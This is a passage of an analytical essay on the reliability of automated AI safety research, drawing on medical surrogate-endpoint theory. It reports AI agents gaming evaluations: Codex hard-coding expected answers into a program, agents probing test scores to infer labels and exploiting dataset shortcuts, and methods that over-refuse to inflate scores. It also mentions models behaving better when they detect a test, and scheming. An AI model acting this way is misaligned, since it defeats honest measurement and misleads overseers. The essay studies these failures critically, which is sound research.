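A search for the highest score can also favor methods that exploit loopholes. Suppose that 30% of the methods agents try are genuine improvements and 10% exploit a loophole, but that a loophole method is three times as likely as a genuine one to finish top of the leaderboard. The winner is then equally likely to be either, and however many ordinary audits it passes, the chance that it is genuine cannot rise above 50%. The threefold figure is invented, but methods that refused too much did score far higher than the rest on two of the single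 jailbreak benchmarks. The leaderboard winner therefore deserves more suspicion than a typical method from the same search.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that human reviewers aren't used to looking for. An agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, revealing to the model that it is being tested. If the model behaves better because of this, the result will replicate in every rerun that keeps the file name.

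Chen and colleagues recognise part of this danger. They write that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more reward-seeking agent could manipulate the evaluation or pick out its best runs.

In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes that reviewers miss. Nineteenth-century physicists believed in an aether that carried light, until experiments and then special relativity led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on this process, because they might discover a mistake only after someone has deployed a dangerous model. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, makes a similar point, that alignment may lack tasks with safe feedback from outcomes. This worry applies less to the August study's main experiments, because researchers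 could run a discriminating test by letting volunteers talk to a sycophantic model with two billion parameters, at little risk to the volunteers. Testing a very capable model for power-seeking in this way would be much riskier.

### Ten papers with one assumption

Even if every individual result is sound, people can combine the results badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each giving evidence that a new model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). All ten may be wrong if they rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, even though they look convincing together.

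An example with invented numbers illustrates how large the error can be. Suppose each paper's experiment gives a reassuring result 80% of the time if the model is not scheming and 40% of the time if it is. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the experiment gives a reassuring result 80% of the time either way. Allowing for that chance, a scheming model produces a reassuring result 44% of the time. A reassuring result from any single paper therefore favours "not scheming" by 80 to 44, or about 1.8 to 1.

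Someone who treats the ten papers as independent will raise that ratio to the tenth power and get odds of about 395 to 1. The correct figure is about 10 to 1, because there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and all ten results are worthless. For a reader who began with even odds, the chance that the model is scheming is therefore 9% rather than 0.25%.

Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to three sources. Agents may share weights and training data, human reviewers may share biases, and research projects may share methods and assumptions. Some of these links are easy to see, such as two papers using the same interpretability technique, but others will be unknown.

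The August study has several links of this kind. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents, the monitor that approved their code and the final review of suspected cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and judged the main Petri audits. A blind spot in either model could affect the results for all ten failures. But the benchmarks came from many research groups, and some use fixed rules instead of a language model to mark answers. Success on ten failures is therefore much better evidence than success on one, but it should not count as ten independent successes.

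In a discussion of the online summary by Bowkis and colleagues, one reader compared the problem to the models that banks used to price credit before 2008. Analysts had estimated the correlations between loans using data from a period when house prices only rose, so the models failed together when prices fell.

Another reader thought overconfidence was the smaller problem. The reader argued that people will discount all AI-generated research because they will know it contains errors they can't locate. Millions of AI-generated papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones would. This reaction seems likely, and it would waste a lot of good work.

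Giving every paper less weight would not correct for the correlation, though. Suppose a cautious reader gives each of the ten papers half weight by taking the square root of its ratio. The combined odds fall to about 20 to 1, still twice the correct figure. If the agents then produce ten more papers that rely on the same theory, the reader's odds rise back to 395 to 1, while the correct odds stay at about 10 to 1.

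A third participant has been building a tool that would list the datasets and assumptions that projects share. If a dataset turned out to be faulty, reviewers could find every result that depends on it. The participant has not yet found a version useful enough to adopt.

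## When an effect on a proxy supports a claim about the outcome

Ten papers that all measure success on benchmarks share the assumption that a method which improves the score will also improve the model's behaviour after release. Medical researchers make a similar assumption about drugs, and they have had more chances to test it because they can follow patients and record who dies. They use the term "surrogate endpoint" for a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, as blood pressure can for heart attacks. A trial that measures blood pressure needs fewer patients and less time than one that counts heart attacks.

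### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. By the 1980s, doctors knew that patients with more of these beats were more likely to die suddenly. They also had drugs that suppressed the beats, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives.

Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a registry entry, describes how 27 clinical centres began to test this in June 1987. Patients first took one of three drugs openly. Only those whose extra beats the drug suppressed entered the main trial, where researchers randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them had died.

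The final report on those two drugs, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), covers 1,498 patients. Of these, 432 took encainide and 425 took its placebo, and 323 took flecainide and 318 took its placebo. The average follow-up was ten months. The table combines the two drugs, with totals from Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991).

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
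|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Patients on the drugs died at 2.4 times the rate of patients on placebo. Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the early results especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from arrhythmia. The researchers kept testing the third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped early, also because of excess deaths.

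There was little doubt about the effect on the proxy, because doctors had confirmed in each patient that the drug suppressed the extra beats. The researchers also recorded milder problems, such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks, and found no difference between the drug and placebo groups, so adding these to the proxy would not have revealed the harm. They found it only by comparing the number of deaths in the two groups. Without the placebo group, doctors might well have attributed the deaths to heart disease, since every patient had already had a heart attack.

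The 1991 report concludes that the mechanisms behind the extra deaths "remain unknown". The trial shows that fewer deaths can't be inferred from fewer extra heartbeats, but it doesn't explain why.

### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a much stricter definition of a surrogate endpoint than the papers he was responding to. Those papers defined a surrogate mainly by its relationship to the true outcome, and one required a measurement "sufficiently well correlated" with it. Prentice wanted the word to cover only measurements that can replace the outcome in a comparison of treatments. By his definition, a test of whether the treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the outcome.

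He turned this into two working criteria. He wrote them for rates of death or disease over time, but with *Z* for the treatment, *S* for the surrogate and *Y* for the outcome, they amount to:

1. P(*Y* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*Y* | *S*)
2. P(*Y* | *S*) ≠ P(*Y*)

The first criterion is that once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, also knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict the outcome. The second is that the surrogate itself helps predict the outcome.

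The invented refusal benchmark easily meets the second criterion. It fails the first because predicting real behaviour from the score also requires knowing how the model was trained. A model that scores 10% may help with 10% of real harmful requests if it is an ordinary model, or 38% if it was trained with recipe Y. For recipe X the figure is 12%, so the benchmark nearly meets the first criterion if X is the only method under study.

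Whether a measure is a surrogate therefore depends on which treatments are being compared. Prentice accepts that blood pressure may be suitable for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but thinks it unlikely to be suitable for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking histories could be used to compare educational programmes to prevent lung cancer, but not drugs meant to prevent it. Similarly, a benchmark may be a good surrogate for one family of training methods and a poor one for another.

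His example of breast cancer screening shows how hard the first criterion is to satisfy. If researchers compare screening programmes by counting advanced cancers instead of deaths, their definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out rarely kill anyone. It must also be narrow enough that women with an advanced cancer face the same risk of death whether or not they were screened. Broadening the definition makes this second requirement harder to meet.

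A pass/fail safety benchmark has the same difficulty. Replies marked as refusals should do almost no harm, and replies marked as failures should be about equally harmful whichever method trained the model. If a method turns complete instructions for a crime into partial ones but the grader still marks the reply as a failure, the second requirement isn't met, and the method has made the model safer without changing its score.

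The criteria are also hard to check. A researcher needs data on the outcome as well as the surrogate, although the surrogate was meant to make outcome data unnecessary. The data must then show that the treatment has no further effect on the outcome once the surrogate is taken into account, and a small study can easily miss such an effect. Molenberghs (2002) adds that the working criteria match Prentice's definition only when the endpoints have two possible values, such as dead or alive.

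Even a surrogate that meets Prentice's definition supports a fairly weak claim. Prentice asks only whether the treatments differ, because a criterion that linked the size of the effect on the surrogate to the size of the effect on the outcome would be much harder to apply. A drug that passes the test may therefore have some effect on deaths, but the test does not show how large that effect is.

### The surrogate paradox

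A treatment can move a proxy and an outcome in opposite directions even when the two are correlated. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the proxy and improving the proxy improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They proved that this can happen even when the proxy meets several published criteria for a surrogate. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, describes a version that assumes only a strong correlation between the proxy and the outcome.

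One cause is that the treatment also worsens the outcome through a path that bypasses the proxy. Suppose a drug suppresses extra heartbeats but is also toxic to the heart, which adds 4 percentage points (an invented figure) to everyone's risk of death.

| | Placebo (1,000 patients) | Drug (1,000 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with few extra beats | 200 | 800 |
| Death rate among them | 2% | 6% |
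| Patients with many extra beats | 800 | 200 |
| Death rate among them | 5% | 9% |
| Total deaths | 44 | 66 |

Within each group, patients with few extra beats are less likely to die. The drug moves 600 people into that safer category, which saves 18 lives (600 × 3%). The poison kills 40 (1,000 × 4%), so there are 22 more deaths overall. If the poison had added less than 1.8 percentage points of risk, the drug would have saved lives on balance. A beneficial effect of the proxy on the outcome is therefore not enough by itself. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* formalizes this by requiring the effect to exceed a positive threshold.

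In a language model, the equivalent of the poison is a side effect of training that the safety score doesn't measure. In the August 2026 study, the best method for each of the ten failures lowered the model's score for following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues point out that each drop is within its confidence interval. But if the comparisons were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. The evidence is weaker than that because the comparisons are not fully independent: several share a starting model, and all use the same prompts. If the drop is real, it could affect safety, for instance by making a model more likely to share a file that a user told it not to share.

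Confounding is another cause. Badly scarred hearts might produce extra beats and also fail more often, even if the beats themselves do no harm. Suppressing the beats would then save nobody, and the drug in the example would cause 84 deaths instead of 66. Randomising who gets the drug doesn't solve this problem. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains that the proxy and the outcome can still share an unmeasured cause. Benchmark scores can be confounded in the same way. If careful developers both train their models to refuse a benchmark's prompts and filter harmful requests before they reach the model, higher refusal scores will go with safer products even if only the filter makes them safer.

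The paradox can also arise when the treatment improves the proxy in some people and worsens it in others. Suppose a different drug affects survival only through extra beats, and fewer extra beats are better for everyone.

| | Effect of the drug | Death rate with many beats | Death rate with few beats | Deaths on placebo | Deaths on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 patients of type A | Suppresses extra beats | 3% | 2% | 18 | 12 |
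| 400 patients of type B | Causes extra beats | 12% | 2% | 8 | 48 |
| All 1,000 patients | 200 more have few beats | | | 26 | 60 |

The drug increases the number of patients with few extra beats from 400 to 600, but deaths more than double. It harms the patients who most needed a steady heartbeat and helps those who had little to gain. This probably doesn't explain the arrhythmia trial, because the researchers admitted only patients whose extra beats the drug had suppressed.

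A safety benchmark has no such admission test. A training method might stop a model from helping with 50 requests for petty fraud but make it help with five requests about weapons that it used to refuse. The new model would pass 45 more prompts, although most people would call it more dangerous. Comparing the two models' results prompt by prompt would reveal the change without new data. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites statistical work on the equivalent problem in patients, which bounds the number of people for whom a favourable proxy could be misleading.

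The same paper proposes its own criterion, which is whether the proxy remains consistent with individual treatment effects across a range of plausible populations.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

1. Within each group, people with a better proxy tend to have a better outcome.
2. The treatment increases, or at least does not reduce, the share of people above every level of the proxy.
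3. At each level of the proxy, treated people do at least as well as untreated people.

Both drugs above meet the first two conditions and fail the third. Among patients with many extra beats, the death rate rises from 5% to 9% with the first drug and from 3% to 12% with the second. The second drug has no direct effect on survival, but it fails because type B patients have replaced type A patients in that group. For a new drug, a researcher can check the second condition from the proxy alone. Checking the first and third requires outcomes for people who took the drug, or a good argument about how the drug works.

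### Comparing effects across many trials

Rather than prove that a proxy captures everything a treatment does, researchers can look at past treatments and ask whether larger effects on the proxy went with larger effects on the outcome. Each randomised trial *i* supplies one point for a regression:

effect on outcome(*i*) = α + β × effect on proxy(*i*) + error(*i*)

The *R*² of this regression is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the proxy effects account for. If it is high, the effect of a similar new treatment on the proxy gives a usable prediction of its effect on the outcome.

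*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) separates this "trial-level" evidence from "individual-level" evidence that patients who do better on the proxy live longer. It compares two proxies used in breast cancer research. One is a complete response, meaning doctors find no remaining cancer after pre-surgery drug treatment. The other is disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning.

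| | Complete response | Disease-free survival |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome it stands in for | Event-free survival | Overall survival |
| Trials | 12 | 8 |
| Patients | 11,955 | 21,480 |
| Link in individual patients | Hazard ratio 0.44 | Correlation 0.90 |
| Trial-level *R*² (95% interval) | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |

A hazard ratio of 0.44 means that patients with a complete response had relapses and similar events at less than half the rate of the others. Complete response therefore helps a doctor predict how a patient is likely to do. But treatments that produced more complete responses did not predictably produce better event-free survival. Critics of this analysis objected that it had only 12 trials, mixed different types of breast cancer and compared very different treatments. These are good reasons to doubt that the true *R*² is as low as 0.03. But as Buyse and colleagues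 argue, they do not justify relying instead on the link in individual patients, which does not show whether a treatment that produces more complete responses will also improve event-free survival.

A good trial-level surrogate can save a lot of time. In the trials behind the second column, it took about six years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die.

Correlating benchmark scores with real behaviour across existing models gives individual-level evidence, with models in place of patients. For the invented benchmark, that correlation was high, at 0.94, even with recipe Y's model included. A trial-level test would compare each training method's effect on the benchmark with its effect on real behaviour. Recipes X and Y have the same effect on the benchmark, but X lowers compliance with real requests by 28 points and Y by 2. If most methods were split between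 ones like X and ones like Y, the effect on the benchmark would be nearly useless for predicting the effect on users.

Trial-level evidence can also go out of date. In advanced colorectal cancer, an analysis of ten trials found an *R*² of 0.98 between effects on progression-free survival (the time before the cancer grows) and effects on overall survival. A later analysis of 22 trials found 0.46. Buyse and colleagues connect the fall with the arrival of better treatments for patients whose cancer had progressed. Doctors can now give these treatments when the cancer grows, which weakens the proxy's link with overall survival.

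AI developers can weaken the link between a benchmark and real harm in the same way. A company whose model gets a bad jailbreak score may add a filter or restrict access before release, so its customers could end up as safe as those of a company with a better score. The benchmark would then predict harm poorly across products, even if it measured the underlying models perfectly.

A drug with a new mechanism may have direct and indirect effects unlike those of the drugs in earlier trials. An automated search for training methods often runs into the same problem, because each unfamiliar method may affect the score in a way that the older evidence doesn't cover.

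The US Food and Drug Administration can grant accelerated approval to a breast cancer drug based on complete response, without waiting for trial-level proof, but it requires evidence of long-term benefit before full approval. A developer could similarly treat a benchmark result as grounds for a limited release while measuring what the model does for users. That would be reasonable only for models whose failures are unlikely to do irreversible damage.

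### Leaderboard rank and Petri scores

In a small trial-level experiment in the August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues tested whether methods with better benchmark scores also did better in Petri's improvised conversations. For deception and prompt injection, they ranked every method that passed the capability check and scored above zero. They then picked four methods from different points in each ranking and ran 100 three-turn audits on each method.

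The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the worst behaviour in each conversation on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On the jailbreak version of the scale, 1 is a clear refusal, 5 to 7 is meaningful partial help with the harmful request, and 8 to 10 is concrete help that someone could act on.

| Place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
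| Bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

In the lower half of the ranking, methods with better benchmark scores also had clearly better audit results. For prompt injection, the middle method achieved 6.2 of the top method's 6.6 points of improvement. For deception, the top method scored slightly worse than the middle one, at 5.65 ± 0.61 compared with 5.42 ± 0.64 (95% intervals). That difference is well within the noise, and the top method could be about 0.7 points safer or 1.1 points less safe.

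The lowest-ranked deception method looks like a case of the surrogate paradox. It slightly improved benchmark scores, and better scores generally went with safer audits, but the model trained with it did worse under Petri than the untrained model. If the small benchmark gains were only noise, there is no paradox. Either way, as Chen and colleagues conclude, a barely positive score is not in itself evidence of a safety gain.

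The main text of the blog version reports simply that Petri scores improve as benchmark scores rise, but the appendix describes the flattening in the upper half as "a question rather than a result" and gives three possible explanations. The benchmarks may have a ceiling, beyond which further gains don't correspond to anything Petri measures. The models may have a floor, because a small model trained for half an hour can become only so safe without losing its abilities. Or the returns may be steady on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 5% to 10% of the headroom helps as much as going from 40% to 80%.

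These explanations have different consequences for someone choosing a method. If the benchmarks have a ceiling, the last part of the agents' search raised scores without further benefit, and some of the gains may come from loopholes. If the models have a floor, the same benchmarks might still be useful for training a larger model. Auditing many more methods from the upper half would help distinguish flat returns from slow ones, and repeating the comparison with longer training would test whether the models have a floor. The scale could also explain part of the flattening for prompt injection, because a method that scores 2.5 can improve by only 1.5 points, whereas deception scores still had plenty of room to fall.

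Four methods are very few for this purpose, because a correlation of 0.9 across four points has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 1 by the usual approximation. The four methods for each failure also came from one search, and agents working on the same failure tended to converge on similar training methods. Comparing them is therefore more like testing several versions of one drug than testing drugs with different mechanisms.

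The runs that admitted only methods rated as surprising give some evidence about whether benchmark scores predict audit results for less familiar mechanisms. On power seeking, the surprising method matched the ordinary winner's benchmark score but was far safer under Petri at every conversation length. On sycophancy, the surprising method scored better on the benchmark but worse in the audit. The difference in benchmark scores did not predict the difference in audit results in either case, though these are only two comparisons.

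Petri is also a proxy, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The same language model invents the scenarios and scores the tested model's behaviour, so misconduct that it doesn't provoke or recognise will not affect the score. Agreement between Petri and the benchmarks still supports the claim that a method works beyond the original test, because Petri's conversations share no format or scenarios with the benchmarks. The claim that the method works with real users needs separate evidence.

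That step becomes harder to justify when agents optimise the Petri score directly. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and used Petri to choose among more than 50 attempts. The best attempt, which used only about 2,400 examples, reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

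Reading this as nearly the same level of safety assumes something close to Prentice's first criterion, namely that two models with similar Petri scores treat users similarly, even if one was trained on a few thousand examples selected for their effect on Petri and the other went through a much broader process. The experiment did not test that assumption, and recipe Y shows one way it can fail.

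## Testing the result on new tasks, formats and models

When nobody can measure how a trained model treats its users, researchers can still test it on cases unlike those used to develop the method. They call this difference a distribution shift. Many shifts don't expose a loophole. For example, the hypothetical Recipe Y, which teaches a model to refuse one benchmark's phrasing, would do just as well on a thousand new prompts in the benchmark's style, but it would fail on harmful requests in ordinary users' words.

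### When a shift exposes a loophole

Colored MNIST, a standard test in image recognition, shows how much depends on the choice of shift. A program must sort handwritten digits, each in one of two colours, into low and high. The designers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a program that reads every digit correctly agrees with the label only 75% of the time. They also linked colour to the labels, so that the colour matches the label 90% of the time in a batch called +90% and 10% of the time in a batch called −90%.

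| Batch | Accuracy using only colour | Accuracy reading the digits perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| +90% | 90% | 75% |
| +80% | 80% | 75% |
| −90% | 10% | 75% |

A program that learned the colour rule on the +90% batch would score ten points lower on the +80% batch but still beat a program that reads the digits. Only the −90% batch would reveal that it relies on colour. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that ordinary training and other methods designed for distribution shifts scored no more than 10.5% on that batch, far worse than guessing. The paper's own method scored about 50 points higher, so the digits were still readable and the low scores came from relying on colour.

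Extra tests don't help if colour relates to the correct answer in the same way in all of them. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) added a +70% batch to the other three, and accuracy on the worst batch was still far below accuracy on the typical one.

A shift in test conditions can distinguish a result that depends on a loophole from a genuine one only if it breaks the link between the loophole and the score while leaving the property being tested intact. Many well-known tests of generalisation weren't built to do this. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces an image benchmark, separates tests that reverse a misleading correlation from tests that only change the surroundings. In one collection of satellite images, for example, the test pictures were taken several years after the training pictures. A classifier may be less accurate on them, but any misleading correlation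 it learned could still hold.

The designers of Colored MNIST knew that colour was the loophole because they put it there. A safety researcher usually has to choose a new test without knowing what to break, and may break the link only partly. Suppose recipe Y's model helps with 10% of harmful requests in the benchmark's phrasing and 38% of the rest, while the model trained with recipe X, which works on harmful requests more generally, helps with 10% and 12%. If a share *q* of the new test's prompts happens to use the old phrasing, then

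difference between Y and X = 26 × (1 − *q*) percentage points

The difference between X and Y is 13 points, which is easy to see, when half the prompts use the old phrasing, but only 2.6 points when nine-tenths do. If the researcher tests each model on a separate sample of 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so the researcher could easily mistake Y for X.

The new test must also measure the same property as the original, which is why Chen and colleagues kept the mechanism the same in the hidden benchmarks of their August 2026 study. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction are both deceptive, but a method that fixes one may not fix the other. If a method aimed at lying under pressure fails a test of lying on instruction, that could mean either that it exploited a loophole or that it fixed only the problem it was designed to fix.

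This requirement makes a failure easier to interpret but narrows the claim that a success can support. Someone who hears that a method "reduces deception" will probably assume it covers both kinds of lying.

A test can also fail to distinguish between methods because the model has no room to change. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on it. Above that range the model had too little room to improve, and below it the model might have been unable to do the task. They also required at least 25 independently graded cases per benchmark, which is a low minimum for comparing methods, although the average was around 200.

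### What a new test can change

Chen and colleagues sort their hidden benchmarks by whether each one changes the scenario, the domain or the format. An auditor can also change the model or the setting it works in.

| Kind of shift | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | New text-adventure games from the same benchmark | Reliance on that benchmark's style or grader |
| Domain | Science questions after general ones | A flaw common to both datasets |
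| Format | A tool-using task after single prompts | A habit that earns credit in every format |
| Model | The same recipe on a larger model | Any loophole in the benchmark, if the benchmark stays the same |
| Deployment setting | A job lasting hours after a short chat | Differences between a simulation and real use |

The mildest shift is a random split, which holds back some of the original data and catches memorised answers very well. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write a program that finds Quranic verses in transcripts of people reciting them. In a first study, the agents could see their errors and the expected answers on the rows that determined their score. All three Codex runs wrote between 19 and 41 verse identifiers directly into the program, and one program contained the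 answer to a particular garbled recording. Codex's average error was about a tenth of Claude's.

For a second study, the researchers split the 258 recordings into 151 for development and 107 for a final test. The hard-coded answers disappeared. In two of the three Codex runs, the error rose from about 0.008 on the development set to 0.087 and 0.079 on the test set, so the near-perfect performance was almost entirely specific to the development data.

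Askarbekuly and colleagues had also stopped printing the expected answers, told the agents about the split and isolated the runs from one another. They accept that they can't say which of the four changes ended the memorisation. The test recordings came from the same app and speech-recognition system as the rest, so a program tuned to that system's common mistakes would do well on both sets.

Their results also give a reason not to discard everything an over-optimising agent produces. The researchers had expected Codex to do worse on the test recordings, but its programs found and separated the verses more accurately than Claude's (an average error of 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude's). One Codex run did badly overall because it mistook one of the test set's only two non-recitation recordings for a recitation.

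### Methods tuned to one benchmark

Chen and colleagues' agents tuned a prompt-injection method to a single benchmark. In a new training run, the method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. A lucky first run therefore can't explain the 70.9%. The gain largely disappears on the other benchmarks, as one would expect if the method exploited a loophole in the one it was tuned to.

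A more charitable explanation is that the method is a real but very narrow defence. The two unseen benchmarks come from a game in which players try to hijack a model or extract a secret from it, and resisting those attacks may require something different from ignoring a stray instruction in a document. Under either explanation, the method would not adequately protect users against prompt injection.

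The jailbreak experiment was larger, with three teams of eight agents. One team optimised for HarmBench, one for JailbreakBench and one for StrongREJECT. Together they proposed 1,188 methods and trained 453, of which 405 passed the checks on general ability and excessive refusal. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT.

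Almost none of this carried over. Each winner's average score elsewhere changed by at most 0.03. That average covers two unseen jailbreak scores and the share of harmless prompts that the model answers. Chen and colleagues report that one of the three scores rose and the other two fell, so at least one jailbreak score must have fallen for each winner. This suggests that the average isn't hiding a model that refused more of everything, gaining on jailbreaks and losing on harmless prompts, though a small fall may be noise.

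Exposing the most tempting loophole, refusing nearly everything, took harmless prompts; a new jailbreak benchmark would not have done it. HarmBench and StrongREJECT both give credit for refusing more, and the methods that failed the refusal check scored far higher on both than those that passed. Some of the rejected models would probably have kept their high scores when moved from one benchmark to the other.

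Testing many different failures at once doesn't remove this loophole either. In the week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, agents optimised ten kinds of behaviour together, all scored by the automated auditor Petri. The highest-scoring submission beat the best acceptable one on nine of the ten. For example, it closed 64.5% of the headroom on sycophancy, compared with 16.7% for the acceptable one, and 57.8% on self-harm, compared with 13.3%. The checks rejected it because it refused or hedged too often on benign requests, a fault shared by 69 of the 73 rejected submissions. A model that declines to answer can't flatter, deceive or give dangerous advice, so refusing can improve all ten scores.

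### Methods tuned to several benchmarks

Results were better in the August study's main searches, where agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had no effect there and each had an even chance of coming out ahead, all ten would do so about one time in a thousand.

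However, even a small improvement is enough to beat the untrained model. The single-benchmark method that closed 2.0% of the headroom on an unseen test also beat it. Ten wins out of ten are good evidence that something carried over in most cases, but they don't measure how much.

The hidden tests for power seeking and privacy used separate parts of benchmarks that the agents had also optimised against, so a trick that depended on the style of those benchmarks could still have worked. The prompt-injection test was more demanding because it moved the model from isolated prompts to working as an agent with tools.

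Petri generated new scenarios, with conversations of one, three or five turns. The selected methods made the models safer than their untrained versions for almost every failure and conversation length, but a large gain on a benchmark didn't guarantee an equally large change in Petri. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 82% of the headroom on the deception benchmarks. In the audits that compared methods from across the leaderboard, the top deception method only reduced the Petri score from 7.5 to about 5.7, where 1 is the safest possible score. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a score of 5.7 still represents a good deal of deceptive behaviour.

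The researchers also applied the selected recipes to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. The gains on the hidden benchmarks persisted, and when tested with Petri, the larger models were at least as safe as their untrained versions. This result supports a broader claim because the researchers changed the test along with the model. Repeating only the original benchmarks would have given weak evidence, since models of any size can exploit a loophole in a benchmark.

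Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, such as rewarding a model for succeeding at programming. A company that applied one of these recipes early and then trained the model for months would need to rerun the tests at the end.

Chen and colleagues conclude that agents should optimise as many benchmarks as possible. Their single-benchmark experiments support this, but they did not test the intermediate case of two benchmarks, and it is still unclear whether the number of benchmarks matters or only the differences between them. Researchers also can't use a benchmark as an independent test once they have given it to the agents, and some failures had so few benchmarks that the researchers already had to split one in two.

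### A shortcut that passed the out-of-distribution test

Anthropic's earlier study of automated researchers contains the best reason not to rely on distribution shifts alone. Wen and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only the labels supplied by a weaker one. Their metric was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The student is the strong model trained on the weak teacher's labels, and the ceiling is that model's score when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80% (invented figures), a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 means the student scores 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it scores 79.4%.

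In Wen and colleagues' study, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a dataset of people's preferences between chat replies. Their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five further days, at a cost of about $18,000. Each PGR averaged results on data like the training data and data from other sources.

The agents could make unlimited submissions and received a score for each. Wen and colleagues recognise that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents kept the model from the best-scoring random seed and used it to train the next one. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct labels for the test questions they were least sure of. The agents also worked at a different scale from the human tuners, so the comparison is better evidence of what nine agents can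 find in 800 hours than of skill.

The mathematics and coding datasets contained shortcuts that neither the teacher nor the student needed to understand. On the mathematics set, where the model had to judge whether a proposed solution was correct, the most common answer to each problem was usually right. On the coding set, agents grouped solutions by which language model seemed to have written them, because some models wrote more correct solutions than others. They also wrote tests and ran the code.

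Wen and colleagues prepared an out-of-distribution test for each set. The mathematics test used problems from a competition for strong school pupils, and the coding test used problems harder than those in the training data. Methods that exploited patterns in the data passed both tests.

The most-frequent-answer rule could survive a move to harder problems. Suppose that 40% of solutions to an ordinary problem reach the right answer and that no single wrong answer attracts more than 10%. On a harder problem, perhaps only 20% are right, but the right answer is still the most frequent. The link between popularity and correctness still holds on the harder problem, as the link between colour and label did in the move from the +90% to the +80% batch of coloured digits.

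A better test would use problems on which the most frequent answer is wrong, or supply only one solution per problem so that no answer is more frequent than another. But a researcher must already know about the shortcut to design either test. Here, people discovered the shortcuts by examining what the agents had done, and Anthropic reports that it disqualified those entries. Reading the method worked better than testing it on new data, so code review is still needed when a method passes an out-of-distribution test.

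### Moving the methods to new data and a larger model

The researchers then took two methods that agents had found on the chat data and tried them on mathematics and coding. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate but could not add or remove components. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the human result was about half as high. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at judging code.

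The second method plausibly failed on code because it relies heavily on what the strong model believes before training, and the model was much worse at judging code than mathematics. The method may well work, but only when the model is already good at judging the task. Repeating the experiment with a model that is already good at judging code would test this.

A final attempt applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of preferences about helpful replies. The score improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account describes it only as one of the best. The method had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the chat data, so the failed transfer did not test the method that reached 0.97.

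The method uses the untrained model's preferences between pairs of replies to correct the weak labels, so those preferences must be clear. On the production data, they were too faint to help. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the preferences poorly. They asked the model to choose between A and B in a single token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. They did not let it reason first, nor did they compare the probabilities it gave to the two full replies.

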